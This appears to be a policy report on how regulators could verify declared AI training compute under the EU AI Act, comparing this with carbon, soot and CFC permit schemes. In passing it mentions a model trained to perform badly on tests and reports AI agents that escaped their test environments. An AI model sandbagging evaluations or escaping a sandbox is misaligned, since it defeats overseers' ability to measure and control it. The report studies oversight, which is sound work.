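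The JRC study mainly proposes using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a fixed level of ability. It recommends raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. These projections suggest that officials would have to keep raising the threshold to keep the number of models manageable.

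Each increase in the threshold would also exempt more capable models, although officials would still monitor the largest ones. According to the JRC study, the compute used for leading models has grown four- to five-fold a year. If a threshold of 10^26 FLOP grew fourfold a year, it would reach 1.6 × 10^27 after two years. If better algorithms also kept doubling the value of each operation every nine months, a model just below the new threshold would match one trained at the start with about 10^28 FLOP, 100 times the original threshold.

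A law could try to correct for this by using "effective compute", which adjusts the total for improvements in algorithms and so would track capability better than FLOP does. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same title as the JRC study, calls it a highly promising measure. But it would be much harder to verify than FLOP, because someone would have to measure how much each improvement contributed. Erben and colleagues say that the necessary experiments are prohibitively expensive at the scale of the largest models, and developers have little reason to share their results.

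*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that these flaws matter less if a developer only has to register its model, because including the wrong model just creates some unnecessary paperwork. A rule that blocked the release of certain models would need a careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that officials could change as the evidence improved.

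## Can a regulator check declared training runs and find undeclared ones?

A regulator can use existing records to catch many careless errors in a declared training run, but it would struggle to catch a developer that falsified its records consistently. It has no dependable way to find a run that nobody declared. *Training Compute Thresholds*, the JRC study, treats under-reporting and failure to report as separate problems because they need different evidence. Nuclear safeguards have a similar distinction between whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete.

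### Comparing a developer's own estimates

The easiest check is to ask the developer for both a hardware estimate and an architecture estimate, with the inputs to each, and see whether they agree. The JRC study proposes treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer broke the rules. Honest estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average and seldom come close to a tenfold gap.

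But a tolerance of ten leaves room for serious misreporting. Suppose a run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer reports that figure correctly from the model's design but claims only 3 × 10^24 from the hardware. The two figures differ by less than a factor of seven, which is within the tolerance. If the regulator then took their geometric mean, it would get 7.7 × 10^24, and a model at twice the EU's threshold would appear to be below it. A regulator could instead ask for an explanation whenever the figures differed by more than, say, a factor of three, since few honest developers would report a gap that large.

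A developer that reports half its actual token count and half its actual chip-hours would pass even a strict tolerance, because the two false estimates would agree. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates can't detect this kind of fraud. To rule it out, the regulator or someone it trusts would need access to the hardware.

An early forecast would make such fraud harder. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer notifying the Commission before a run should describe the cluster for each phase of training, the utilisation it expects, and the shortest and longest planned durations. If the developer later reported using much less compute than it had forecast, it would have to explain what had changed.

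### Energy records

Energy use offers a third estimate. The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, training time and "known or estimated" energy consumption, and to hand over the relevant documentation on request.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, which at 1.275 kilowatts per chip is about 39 gigawatt-hours. If another developer did an identical run but declared half the chip-hours, the declared figure would correspond to about 20 gigawatt-hours, and a meter reading of 39 would contradict it.

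The check works only if the energy figure comes from a meter, but the law also accepts an estimate. A developer that calculated its energy use from its declared chip-hours would get a matching figure even if the chip-hours were false. A meter that covers a whole building also records the power used for experiments and for answering users, so the regulator would need readings for each hall over short periods and a record of which jobs ran there.

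Utilisation is also hard to infer from energy use. Across the typical range of 20% to 60%, those 39 gigawatt-hours could correspond to between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Energy records are therefore better for checking the declared chip-hours than the total FLOP.

### What a cloud bill shows

Cloud companies can provide evidence that doesn't come from the developer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes making them intermediaries for regulators, much as banks keep records and check identities to prevent money laundering. They would record large customers' compute use, help verify what those customers report, and in some cases cut off customers that break the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates using billing records for this purpose as possible now, and notes that companies also collect data on network layout and power draw.

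A cloud bill puts an upper limit on how much a customer could have computed. An H100 running constantly at its 16-bit peak would take 2.8 million hours to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, or 1.4 million hours in 8-bit arithmetic. A customer that rented only 1 million H100-hours from all its suppliers could not have reached the threshold on those chips. One that rented 10 million could have reached it easily, but it might also have used most of those hours for experiments or for running finished models, so the bill alone can't show that it broke the law.

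Cloud companies can identify possible training runs from how customers use their chips. Renting tens of thousands of chips together on a fast network for weeks suggests a large training run. Software can also classify jobs from their power use, network traffic and processor activity. In one set of tests, such software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

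Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms if large training runs were rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were large training runs and the software misclassified 5% of each kind of job, it would correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. Only about one flag in six would be right.

The EU also includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, which looks like ordinary inference to a cloud company. Even software that perfectly separated training from inference would therefore miss this compute. According to Heim and colleagues, cloud companies also can't tell what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

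Billing records help less when the developer is also the cloud company, as at Google. The firm may keep an internal record of chip-hours, but no outside company produces it. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal computing, so that a firm couldn't avoid them by claiming it has no customer. This would ensure that a record exists, but the regulator would still be relying on the developer's word.

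Separate companies may not be fully independent either. A cloud company that reported on one of its largest customers would face much the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat, whom the polluting plants chose and paid.

### Looking for undeclared runs

Under the AI Act, a regulator can start its search for undeclared training runs with the models available in Europe. Erben and colleagues describe the task as finding out who has enough computing power for a large run, then checking that none of them has released a model in the EU without notifying the Commission. A treaty that limited training itself would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would also have to look for unreleased models.

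"Know your customer" rules would identify developers that rent their chips. A cloud company would have to find out who ultimately owns any customer that rents more than a set amount of compute, and what the customer wants it for. The revoked Executive Order 14110 called for cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to large domestic customers.

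Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested in 2023 that cloud companies keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when it reaches set fractions of the legal threshold. The companies wouldn't need to see the customer's code. Most customers would never trigger a warning, since a run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million by the JRC study's figure.

These duties show who could have trained a large model, but not whether they did. If a developer rents from several companies, none of them sees its total computing use, so an authority would have to add up the amounts they report for customers with the same ultimate owner. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* discusses a stricter rule, in which a cloud company would provide the chips for a large run only after checking that the developer had notified the authorities. This could stop an undeclared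 run before it began, but it wouldn't affect developers that use their own chips or rent in a country that hasn't adopted the rule.

A map of large clusters would cover many of the developers that own their chips. A regulator could compile one from company announcements, compulsory reports, chip sellers' records of large sales and the methods described earlier for finding data centres. It could then check which owners on the map had not declared a model. A company with 100,000 AI chips and no declared model would be worth questioning, although it might be using the chips to serve customers.

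Monitoring power use would do little to help a regulator find smaller training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. That averages 150 kilowatts, about as much as 15 H100 servers use. The paper also reports no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

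A regulator could also estimate a released model's training compute by testing the model, because a language model's prediction errors fall smoothly, on average, as training compute increases. The JRC study suggests this for spot checks on models that their developers say are well below the threshold. The method needs no confidential information, but the estimate would be very rough because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. At the rate of progress used in earlier examples, a new model could match a three-year-old one trained with 10^25 FLOP while using only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

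Distillation from a more powerful model can have a similar effect, and a developer could also train its model to do badly on the tests. An unexpectedly good score would justify a request for records, but it wouldn't prove that the developer had hidden anything.

Whistleblowers can reveal a run that leaves no public trace. A large run involves engineers, contractors and often a cloud company's staff, any of whom might know that the declared figure is false or that no declaration exists. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, now has a tool that lets people report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

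The tool is for people with a professional connection to an AI developer. It may or may not be open to employees of the developer's cloud supplier, but Erben and colleagues want whistleblower protection to cover them too. A report backed by documents could be stronger evidence than anything a regulator could infer from outside, but a lack of reports doesn't show that a developer is honest.

### Training across many sites

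Large training runs have usually taken place in one data centre, or a few close together, because the chips must constantly exchange results. Newer training methods need less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, at ordinary internet speeds.

Those models are small by current standards. Training one on as much text as Llama 3.1 405B used would take about 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. Their results therefore don't show that a frontier run would work equally well across many sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led by researchers at Oxford, nonetheless assumes that large runs across many sites will become practical with little loss of efficiency. It makes this assumption to find verification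 methods that would still work if the technology improved.

A threshold for total training compute would still apply to such a run, because the total doesn't depend on where the chips are. Thresholds for cluster size or network speed could miss it, as could a search for very large buildings. Software that classifies cloud jobs also becomes less accurate when a developer splits the work among providers. If training across many sites became common, regulators would have to rely more on knowing who owns or rents the chips, and inspect small data centres as well as large ones.

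### Logs signed by the chip

Chips could keep records of their own work, which would help a regulator both check declared runs and find undeclared ones. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips periodically save a snapshot of the model they are training. The chip's built-in software would compute a hash of the snapshot, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. It would then store the hash or send it to a server that the inspectors trust.

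Inspectors would later collect the logs from a sample of chips. The developer would have to provide a transcript of the training run, with snapshots that match the logged hashes. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the run to check that each snapshot led to the next. This builds on "proof-of-learning", a method from Jia and colleagues in which a developer records its snapshots and the order of its data so that others can replay parts of the training.

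Repeating even a small part of a large run takes substantial computing power. For Llama 3.1 405B, 1% of the training would be about 308,000 chip-hours, or 13 days on 1,000 H100s. The developer would also have to let someone use its data and code. Shavit judged that zero-knowledge proofs, which could verify the run without revealing the data or code, were too inefficient at this scale. He suggested running the checks on a neutral cluster agreed on by the developer and the inspectors.

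An undeclared run would appear as log entries that matched no transcript. If a run used 1% of all registered chips, inspectors who checked the logs of about 300 random chips would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that took part. The logs would remain after the run ended, when an ordinary inspection of the building would find nothing. But inspectors would need a complete register to sample from, and the method would miss chips without the logging software.

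Another proposal is for each chip to count its operations. The H100 already has debugging counters that do this, but the owner can access them through the chip's firmware. These counters could work for domestic regulation of cooperative companies. One more secure design would add thousands of small circuits to each chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100's area. Another would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip.

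Counters in new chips would not measure computing done on the chips already in use. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had a secure counter, chips without one would fall to about 16% of total capacity after two years. But today's chips, equivalent to about 20 million H100s, would still be enough for many runs above the legal thresholds.

### Verification hardware in data centres

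Harack and colleagues see more promise in placing verification hardware elsewhere in the data centre, such as in the networking equipment. Governments that distrust each other could build simple devices together in older chip factories, or test them thoroughly. They can't do this with an advanced AI chip, because examining its whole structure would destroy it.

The devices would record cryptographic commitments, short strings that can later be used to verify the data but don't reveal it. The developer would later take the data and code to a neutral data centre both sides had helped to build and secure. Computers there would confirm that the material matched the commitments and run a program both sides had approved, for example to check that a training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP. The inspectors would learn only the result. Both sides would also have to inspect and monitor the original data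 centre to make sure no traffic bypassed the devices.

An alternative is to create the commitments with "confidential computing", a feature of leading AI chips that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. This approach could be available sooner because the hardware already exists, but similar protections on ordinary processors have repeatedly turned out to have security flaws. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that confidential computing would withstand every attack by a state.

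The board describes two simpler kinds of device, tamper-detecting meters that record each chip's energy use and monitors that record communication between chips. Neither would reveal what a chip was computing, but together they could provide independent estimates of chip-hours and evidence of which chips had worked together.

| Proposal | What exists | Main gap | Time estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
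| Signed training logs | published methods for replaying parts of a run | a secure and efficient way to check the logs | none given |
| Secure operation counters on new chips | detailed designs | no working prototype | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread widely |
| Confidential computing | built into leading AI chips | not yet available for jobs using many GPUs, as of April 2026 | Nvidia suggested its next generation would support them |
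| Separate verification hardware | mature networking and cryptography | the specific devices still need designing and testing | as little as several months |

Harack and colleagues' estimate of several months covers only the separate devices. They say the network-based scheme raises many unanswered questions about difficulty, cost and time. Overall, they judge that governments can't verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. The five-year estimate seems a better basis for planning, since a full scheme would also need inspections and a neutral data centre. But experts disagree widely even about that estimate. For hardware that could verify an agreement between states, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

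### What the EU can reach, and what it has asked for

About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to the JRC study. The AI Act lets the Commission demand records from a developer that offers its model in the EU, wherever it was trained. Requiring a foreign cloud company to identify its customers or hand over billing records would be harder and need either enforcement beyond the EU's borders or help from the other country's government.

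Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative, in which developers would ask their cloud companies for records as proof of compliance. A dishonest developer could decline, but if most others took part, the Commission would know which developers to examine more closely.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the AI Office gained 38 staff and that officials can request documents and interview employees. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

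The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date may be more reliable because Mätzler's firm represents AI developers.

Some requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq doesn't list training compute among the topics. There is no public sign that the Commission had requested or checked any compute figures by early December, though it may have asked for some without announcing it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had found in April that the EU, the United States and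 the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of verifying such figures.

In November, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They argued in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

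On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies had filed incident reports, as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. An undeclared training run would be less likely to reach the press, because it need not affect anyone outside the company.

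## In what order did other schemes measure, report and require permits?

Europe's AI Office depends on figures it can't check. Authorities that set out to limit carbon dioxide, factory soot and ozone-destroying chemicals had the same problem, and they introduced measurement, reporting and permits in different orders. Some collected reports for years before requiring permits. The EU's carbon market issued permits about a year before it had a verified emissions figure for any plant.

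### The EU carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System opened in January 2005 with a three-year trial covering around 11,400 power stations and factories. Governments gave the plants nearly all their permits, called allowances, for free, so the total they gave away was effectively the cap on emissions.

To decide how many allowances each plant should get, governments needed data on its past emissions, which nobody had previously had a reason to collect. *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006) explains that countries had reasonably good figures for national emissions, but the plants in the market produced only 30% to 70% of those emissions. In 2004 governments asked industry for the missing plant data. Companies supplied it largely voluntarily, and officials had little time to verify it.

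A company that reported higher past emissions could expect more free allowances, so it had a reason to choose the higher figure when it was unsure. Countries also calculated the baseline differently, averaging emissions over two to six years, and the UK let plants leave out their lowest figures. Ellerman and Buchner warn against exaggerating the upward bias, because officials compared the figures with other information and companies did not want competitors to inflate theirs.

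The first verified figures came out in spring 2006. Governments had given plants 2,087.9 million allowances for 2005, and the plants had emitted 2,006.6 million tonnes, leaving a surplus of 3.9%. British plants emitted 17.7% more than their allowances covered, while Lithuanian plants needed only about half of theirs.

The price had already crashed by the time the full data appeared. On 25 April the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7% and 15% less than their allowances, and the price fell by about a tenth. France, Spain and part of Belgium then published their figures. By 28 April an allowance cost €13.35, 54% less than four days earlier. IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006) reports a price of €11.50 on 2 May.

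Most of the price crash happened as countries published their data one by one, two weeks before the EU-wide release. The European Wind Energy Association (EWEA) blamed the crash on a botched release. According to its *Emissions trading scheme flawed allocation process exposed* (2007), the EU-wide data appeared on the Friday before the official publication date, Monday 15 May, when 849 of 9,829 installations had still not reported. A single release time for all countries would have been fairer to traders, but the price would still have dropped.

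Poor data explains only part of the surplus. A plant that cut its emissions in order to sell allowances would also have some left over, as would one that produced less than expected. Ellerman and Buchner try to separate these cases by comparing a country's overall surplus with the combined surplus of all the plants that had allowances to spare:

net ratio = overall surplus ÷ combined surplus of plants with allowances to spare

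In Lithuania the ratio was 1, because almost no plant was short of allowances. A country where some plants had too many allowances and others too few would have a ratio nearer zero. Ellerman and Buchner suspect over-allocation where the ratio is above 0.6, though they admit the threshold is hard to set. The countries above 0.6 had a combined surplus of about 100 million allowances.

The European Commission had already made governments cut 290 million allowances from their three-year plans. Without those cuts, the 2005 surplus would have been more than twice as large. The Commission could therefore restrain governments even with poor data, but it didn't cut enough. According to EWEA, the Commission said it had to make concessions to heavy lobbying to get the market started. Better records would have made the excess allowances easier to see, but industry would still have lobbied for them.

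The poor baseline also makes it hard to tell how much the market reduced emissions. Emissions in 2005 were 3.4% below the baseline, even though the EU economy had grown by almost 6% since 2002. This suggests that plants made some real cuts. However, if companies had overstated their past emissions by 3.5%, that would account for the whole fall.

Ellerman and Buchner add that the American sulphur market had a similar shock when its first auction showed much less demand than expected. Traders can misjudge any new market, so bad records may not have been the only cause of the EU's crash.

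A Commission official argued at the time that the first full year had provided "a much better fact-based platform" (IEMA). But Ellerman and Buchner (2008) find a surplus over 2005 and 2006 together, with emissions about 3% below allowances. Trial allowances were almost worthless by the end of 2007. Plants generally couldn't carry them over into 2008, which kept the mistake from creating a large surplus in the next period.

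### Shipping in the EU

The EU did the opposite with ships, putting reporting first. In June 2013 the Commission set out three steps: reporting emissions, then setting reduction targets, then further measures such as a market, according to *New EU carbon dioxide emissions regulations from 1 January 2018* (2015), a note from the marine insurer Gard. The European Parliament's *Monitoring, reporting and verification of carbon dioxide emissions from maritime transport* (2015) describes the regulation that followed as the first step of a staged approach.

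Shipowners had to submit monitoring plans by the end of August 2017 and start monitoring in January 2018. According to IEMA's *Regulation (EU) 2015/757* (2015), an accredited verifier had to check each year's report, which was due the following April, and each ship then had to carry a document proving compliance. A port inspector could therefore spot a ship that hadn't reported by checking for the document, without recalculating the ship's emissions.

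The duty applied to ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume. DGRM's *Monitoring, Reporting and Verification System (MRV)*, a page from Portugal's maritime authority, says these ships made up about 55% of those calling at EU ports but produced about 90% of the emissions. On those figures, the threshold left out almost half the ships but only about a tenth of the emissions, because the average ship above it emitted more than seven times as much as the average ship below it.

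The EU regulation based monitoring on fuel consumption, which ships already had to document. According to the trade publication SAFETY4SEA's *New EU Regulation requires a system for MRV shipping emissions*, the Commission's proposal let owners rely entirely on existing records, such as fuel delivery notes.

The European Commission phased in permits after shipping companies had reported their emissions for six years. Companies had to surrender allowances in 2025 for 40% of their 2024 emissions, and in 2026 for 70% of their 2025 emissions. From 2027 they must surrender allowances for all the emissions they report. A ship that emitted 20,000 tonnes every year would need 8,000 allowances in 2025, 14,000 in 2026 and 20,000 in 2027.

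The phase-in also gave owners and verifiers time to find errors while each error cost less. If the same ship overstated its emissions by 5%, or 1,000 tonnes, it would need 400 extra allowances in the first year and 1,000 in the third.

The main drawback was delay, as more than 12 years passed between the Commission's strategy and the first deadline for surrendering allowances, in September 2025. The reports also covered only carbon dioxide until 2024, according to *MRV Regulation*, from the EU's maritime safety agency (EMSA). Ships that run on liquefied natural gas can also leak methane, so six years of data left out an emission that matters for those ships.

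### China's national carbon market

China's national carbon market started with power companies. It opened in July 2021, after repeated delays, and its first cycle covered 2,162 companies with emissions of about 4.5 billion tonnes, according to China Daily. The second cycle covered 2,257 companies emitting about 5.1 billion tonnes, more than 40% of the country's carbon dioxide emissions, according to the Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *Progress Report of China's National Carbon Market (2024)* (2024).

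The reporting threshold in 2022 was annual emissions of 26,000 tonnes, according to China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment's explanation of its rules, *《关于做好2022年企业温室气体排放报告管理相关重点工作的通知》解读* (2022). The average company in the market emitted about 2.3 million tonnes, nearly 90 times the threshold, so few could have avoided reporting by slightly understating their emissions.

Large emitters in China had been filing annual reports for several years before trading began, but the figures were still unreliable. In late 2021 the ministry sent 31 teams to check companies' reports. They found that one testing company knew some power companies had kept no coal samples from 2019 and 2020 and suggested that they supply fake ones. It also altered the dates of its tests (Hou 2022, *Monitoring companies slammed for enabling false carbon emission reports*).

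The verifiers were little better. At SinoCarbon, the employees who signed verification reports had taken no part in the verification, and the firm ignored falsified tests and obvious arithmetic errors. Staff at another verifier walked around a site and took photographs, then claimed to have checked records that didn't exist. The ministry called accurate data the market's "lifeline", according to the South China Morning Post's *China's environment ministry slams firms falsifying carbon data*.

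The rule for missing data made the problem worse. A company without monthly coal samples had to use a default carbon content of 0.03356 tonnes per gigajoule. S&P Global (2022), drawing partly on SinoCarbon's account, explains that this high default encouraged some companies to fake samples. SinoCarbon had an interest in blaming the rule, but the arithmetic supports its account. If a company emitted 5 million tonnes from coal containing 0.028 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule, the default would raise its reported emissions to about 6 million tonnes. At the market's opening price of roughly 48 yuan, the extra million allowances would cost about 48 million yuan.

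Fines for false data could be very small by comparison. Climate Cooperation China reports that Anhui province fined one of its 69 companies 20,000 yuan after the first cycle, while Shanxi penalised four of 63. High default values can encourage companies to measure well, as they do under the American sulphur rules. But China applied them to 2019 and 2020, before the market opened, so a company that hadn't kept samples from those years could no longer collect them honestly.

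The ministry lowered the default in June 2022 and changed much of the rest of the system. Companies now submit their main figures every month, with supporting documents, and officials at three levels of government review them. The ministry cut the number of formulas for power companies from 27 to 12, partly by using quantities that companies can measure directly. It also sent inspectors to about 538 companies in three campaigns. Authorities imposed 54 penalties for poor data. Together, the penalties and cancelled allowances were worth 1.4 billion yuan.

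In August 2023, China's highest court and its chief prosecutors' office made falsification by verifiers and testing companies a crime. National regulations added tougher penalties from May 2024. Some regions also retested coal samples that companies had kept, which checked the laboratory's work as well as the paperwork.

The ministry says these changes worked. Verifiers found about 36% fewer problems in 2023 than a year earlier, and companies have filed all their monthly records on time since March 2023. But records filed on time can still be false, and verifiers may have found fewer problems because they looked less carefully. Independent retests of the coal would be better evidence.

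China avoided a large surplus of allowances by allocating them according to how much electricity and heat each company produced. The ministry set the 2022 benchmarks using 2021 emissions. The surplus was 0.03% for 2021 and 0.25% for 2022. Allocating by output protects the market from a badly chosen cap, but the total number of allowances can grow if companies generate more power.

China's carbon market has since added steel, cement and aluminium, and now covers more than 60% of national emissions, according to NPC Observer's *State Council's 2025 Report on China's Climate Actions and "Dual Carbon" Efforts*. Xinhua's *China's national carbon market maintains stable operation in 2025* (2026) lists 2,087 power, 232 steel, 962 cement and 97 aluminium companies in the market in 2025. The government plans to cover all major industrial emitters by 2027, according to Xinhua's *China aims to cover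 key industrial emitters in carbon market by 2027* (2025).

Allowance rules can still arrive late. In September 2026, China's environment ministry issued a plan that covered power companies' allowances for 2025 as well as 2026 (LexisNexis, *MEE Releases Allowance Allocation Plan for National Carbon Market*, 2026). Waiting until a year is over gives officials better data for setting allowances, but companies can't plan their emissions cuts around a limit they don't yet know.

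### Soot permits in Surat

The best evidence about order comes from Surat, an industrial city in Gujarat, because researchers ran randomised trials of reporting and then of permits there. In 2013 the state regulator required a sample of plants, most of which made textiles and burned solid fuel, to install devices that continuously measure the soot and dust (particulate matter) in their chimneys. The rollout took until 2019. Plants could install the devices easily, but didn't always run them enough to give reliable readings.

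In *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020) tested what happened when plants reported their readings but didn't need permits. They compared 130 plants that had to report with 128 that didn't. From March 2018 the regulator sent a message each week to the five plants with the worst excess emissions or the most missing data. A plant that stayed on the list got a letter, then a meeting, and after four weeks an inspection.

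Reporting made no detectable difference to pollution. The estimated effect was a fall of 20 milligrams per cubic metre, compared with an average of 185, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about 76 to a rise of about 37, so a substantial benefit is still possible. The plants in the comparison group were also installing the devices, which may have changed their behaviour too.

A simpler reason to expect little effect was that the regulator couldn't legally punish a plant for what its monitor recorded. The reported figures could trigger a visit, but the regulator had to send someone to take a sample in person, and only that sample counted as evidence.

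Permits changed this in a trial that randomly assigned 162 plants to a pollution market and left 156 under the old rules (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2023, *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*).

*The Impact of an Emissions Trading Scheme on Economic Growth*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that supports such trials, gives a smaller sample of 292 plants. The market opened in September 2019 after two practice rounds with fake money, and ran until April 2021 with a break of about nine months for the Covid-19 lockdown.

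Each permit let a plant emit one kilogram of particulate matter within a period of four to six weeks. The regulator gave plants 80% of the permits for free, in proportion to the capacity of their boilers and heaters, and offered the rest at auction. If a plant failed to report data, the regulator assumed increasingly high values for its emissions. Plants also had to pay a deposit, from which the regulator could deduct fines.

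The regulator enforced the rules from the first period, when one plant emitted 4,716 kilograms but held permits for only 1,456. The regulator fined it 200 rupees for each of the 3,260 missing permits. The total, 652,000 rupees, was more than ten times what the permits would have cost. The plant also hadn't paid its deposit, so the regulator ordered it to close until it paid both the deposit and the fine. After that, compliance was almost perfect.

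The journal version of *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports that plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, while only 66% of plants complied under the old rules. The comparison isn't exact, because the old rules limited the concentration of soot rather than its total mass. Plants in the market also emitted 20% to 30% less than plants outside it. The size of this reduction depends on how the researchers filled gaps in the data, but they found a reduction with every method they used.

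The regulator set the first cap too high even though monitors were in place. It allowed 280 tonnes a month, based on assumptions about how hard plants ran and how much gas left their chimneys. Better data showed that both assumptions were too high, and the regulator lowered the cap to 170 tonnes. The error was larger than the EU's but did less lasting damage because each permit expired within weeks. Emissions fell because of both the tighter cap and better enforcement, and the trial can't fully separate their effects.

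The permits also improved reporting. By the end of the trial more than 85% of plants were reporting each week, and those in the market had started reporting sooner because missing data cost them money. The Gujarat government later brought all the original plants into the market and launched another market in Ahmedabad, according to The Week's *India's first pollution market cuts emissions* (2025).

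### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Millions of people used products containing CFCs, but few companies made the chemicals. The treaty therefore limits what each country produces and what it consumes, and it defines consumption without counting a single user:

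consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that made 100,000 tonnes, imported 10,000 and exported 30,000 would have consumed 80,000. The treaty weights each chemical by how much it damages the ozone layer, so one tonne of a particularly harmful chemical can count as ten tonnes of an ordinary CFC. Production excludes any amount that a company destroys or turns entirely into other chemicals.

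The United States had five CFC producers in the late 1980s. The Environmental Protection Agency gave them and the importers tradable allowances based on their production and imports in 1986. Refrigerator factories and repair shops needed no allowances, but they paid more for CFCs as supplies shrank. Officials could use production and trade records that companies already kept, so they didn't need a long reporting period first. The first limits took effect in 1989, less than two years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol.

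Illegal trade in CFCs followed in the 1990s. Rich countries ended most CFC production by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010, so smugglers could buy CFCs legally in one country and sell them in another. The United States also taxed CFCs, at $5.35 a pound in 1995, so a smuggler who evaded the tax on a 30-pound cylinder saved about $160. Some smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, because companies could still legally import recycled CFCs. Others falsely declared that they would re-export them.

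The consumption formula doesn't count smuggled goods. If someone smuggled 5,000 tonnes into the country in the example, its recorded consumption would still be 80,000 tonnes. In 1997 the treaty's members agreed to require licences for imports and exports, which let officials compare one country's records with another's.

Licences don't reveal undeclared factories. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries had declared almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Scientists could detect the increase because CFC-11 mixes into the air and stays there for decades. Without such independent measurements, regulators might not have known about it.

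### Producers or users

The strongest argument for regulating producers is that officials have fewer firms to watch. Producers also usually keep better records than small users, and a limit on production affects even users whom inspectors would never find. Producers pass the cost down the chain through higher prices. The EU's planned second carbon market takes this approach to road fuel and heating by putting the duty on fuel suppliers instead of drivers and households.

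This works well if each unit produced does roughly the same harm, whoever uses it. Most of the carbon in coal becomes carbon dioxide when someone burns it, so officials get similar figures whether they measure the fuel or the gas leaving the chimney. Most CFCs eventually escape unless someone destroys them, although those in old refrigerators and foam may take decades. A limit on production therefore controls the eventual damage better than it controls emissions in any particular year.

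Soot is different because users can filter it. Greenstone and colleagues report that a cheap cyclone filter removes 60% to 90% of particulate matter, while a scrubber removes more than 95%. A plant with a cyclone that removes 60% would therefore emit at least eight times as much as a plant that burns the same coal with a scrubber. If plants needed a permit for each tonne of coal, both would pay the same and neither would have a reason to install a better filter.

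The Santiago scheme that Montero studied shows the danger of regulating a poor proxy for the harm. Its permits were based on boiler capacity because the authorities couldn't measure emissions well. Greenstone and colleagues conclude that the scheme reduced emissions little, a less favorable conclusion than Montero's. In Surat, most plants emitted between half and twice what their free permits covered, which suggests that boiler capacity was a poor guide to emissions there too.

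Producers can also profit from a limit. When a government restricts CFC production, the few companies still allowed to make CFCs can charge more. The American tax recovered some of this windfall but also made smuggling more profitable. Governments could also recover it by auctioning the permits.

Finally, when a regulator can't inspect producers because they are outside its jurisdiction, it can still make users comply at the border. Requirements on Europe's marine fuel suppliers would probably have encouraged ships to refuel elsewhere, so the EU regulated the shipping companies that use its ports.

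### How the five schemes compare

| Scheme | Covered first | Main records | Reporting before permits | Main early problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU carbon market | power stations and large factories | companies' own past figures | no verified reports | too many allowances |
| EU shipping | ships above 5,000 gross tonnage | fuel records | six years | long delay |
| China | power companies | coal records and laboratory tests | several years | falsified data |
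| Surat | plants with large boilers | new chimney monitors | up to two years | first cap too high |
| American CFC controls | five producers, and importers | production and trade records | little | smuggling |

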